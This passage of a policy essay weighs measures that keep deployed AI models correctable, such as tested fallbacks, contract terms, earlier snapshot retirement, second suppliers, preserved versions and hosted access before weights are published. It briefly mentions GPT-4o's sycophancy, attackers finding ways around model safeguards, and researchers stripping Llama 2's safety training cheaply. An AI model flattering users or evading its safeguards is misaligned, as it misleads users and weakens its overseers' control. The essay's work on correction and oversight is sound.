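A rule that applies to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of staging a release. So far, the US government has asked for limits on individual models, and such requests can't bind developers in other countries. Staging is therefore easiest to defend when it is short or when the developer is well ahead of its competitors.

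### Keeping correction possible without slowing adoption

Developers and customers can also make a model easier to correct, however fast people adopt it. Most of the measures below reduce dependence on the model, and only the last deals with copies that nobody can recall.

| Measure | What it makes easier to reverse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback | A customer's dependence on one model | Regular testing, and staff or software kept ready |
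| Contract that permits sudden change | The developer's obligation to keep serving a faulty model | Less certainty for customers, who may want a lower price |
| Shorter life for snapshots | Dependence that builds up around an old version | More frequent migrations; experiments that nobody can repeat |
| More than one supplier | Dependence on one company | Duplicate contracts, security checks and training |
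| Preserved earlier versions | A release or withdrawal that turns out to be a mistake | Capacity to run them, and protection against theft |
| Hosted access before weights | The spread of copies, until publication | A wait for researchers and people who need a local copy |

Tested fallbacks help most directly, because they reduce the harm that makes a developer or government hesitate to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that safety-critical customers prepare to move to an earlier model, to ordinary software or to human operators. Human operators can take over only if they are still on staff and still know how to do the job. A hospital could check this by running on its fallback for a day every few months, though service would be slower on those days. In some settings no fallback is good enough, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to limit the AI's role from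 the start, as with the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

Contracts are a cheaper way to keep correction possible. O'Brien and colleagues recommend terms that let the developer restrict a model suddenly and require customers to have a backup plan. Such terms remove one reason for delay, the fear of being sued for interrupting a promised service. But they don't ensure that a hospital can still treat its patients without the model. Customers who most need reliability may also refuse them, as the Pentagon's complaint about models that shut down unexpectedly suggests.

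Retiring snapshots sooner would leave fewer old versions to correct and give customers less time to build around each one. But customers would have to migrate more often. If a migration takes a small team two weeks, as it eventually did at Tursio, migrating once a year uses about 4% of the team's time, and migrating twice uses 8%. More practice may not make customers more punctual, since projects in Kim's study missed the deadline as often on their second or later retirement as on their first. Early retirement also suits scientists less well than software companies, because scientists may need the same version years later.

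The value of a second supplier depends on how likely both are to fail together. Suppose that each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of having to withdraw its models in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, a customer has a 0.04% chance of losing both that year. If half of each supplier's withdrawals affect both suppliers, because their models share a weakness or one order covers them both, the chance is 1%. Adding the second supplier then only halves the risk of being left without a model, and the customer pays for the extra security checks and staff training either way.

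Preserved versions are useful only if the developer can run them for everyone at short notice, as Anthropic could with Claude Opus 4.8 when it shut off Fable. If attackers have learned new ways around a model's safeguards, the developer may also have to patch the old version before users can safely return to it.

The developer of an open-weight model can offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy might well appear during the hosted period, and the developer could correct it before anyone else has a copy.

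Stability AI tried a staged rollout in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images. The weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began, according to Solaiman. Staged rollout therefore depends on keeping the weights secure, and each partner that receives a copy early adds to the risk of a leak.

Hosted use also can't show what people will do once they can alter the model. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer that plans to publish weights would have to attempt such changes itself first, and publish only if the altered model isn't too dangerous. Otherwise, it can keep the original hosted.
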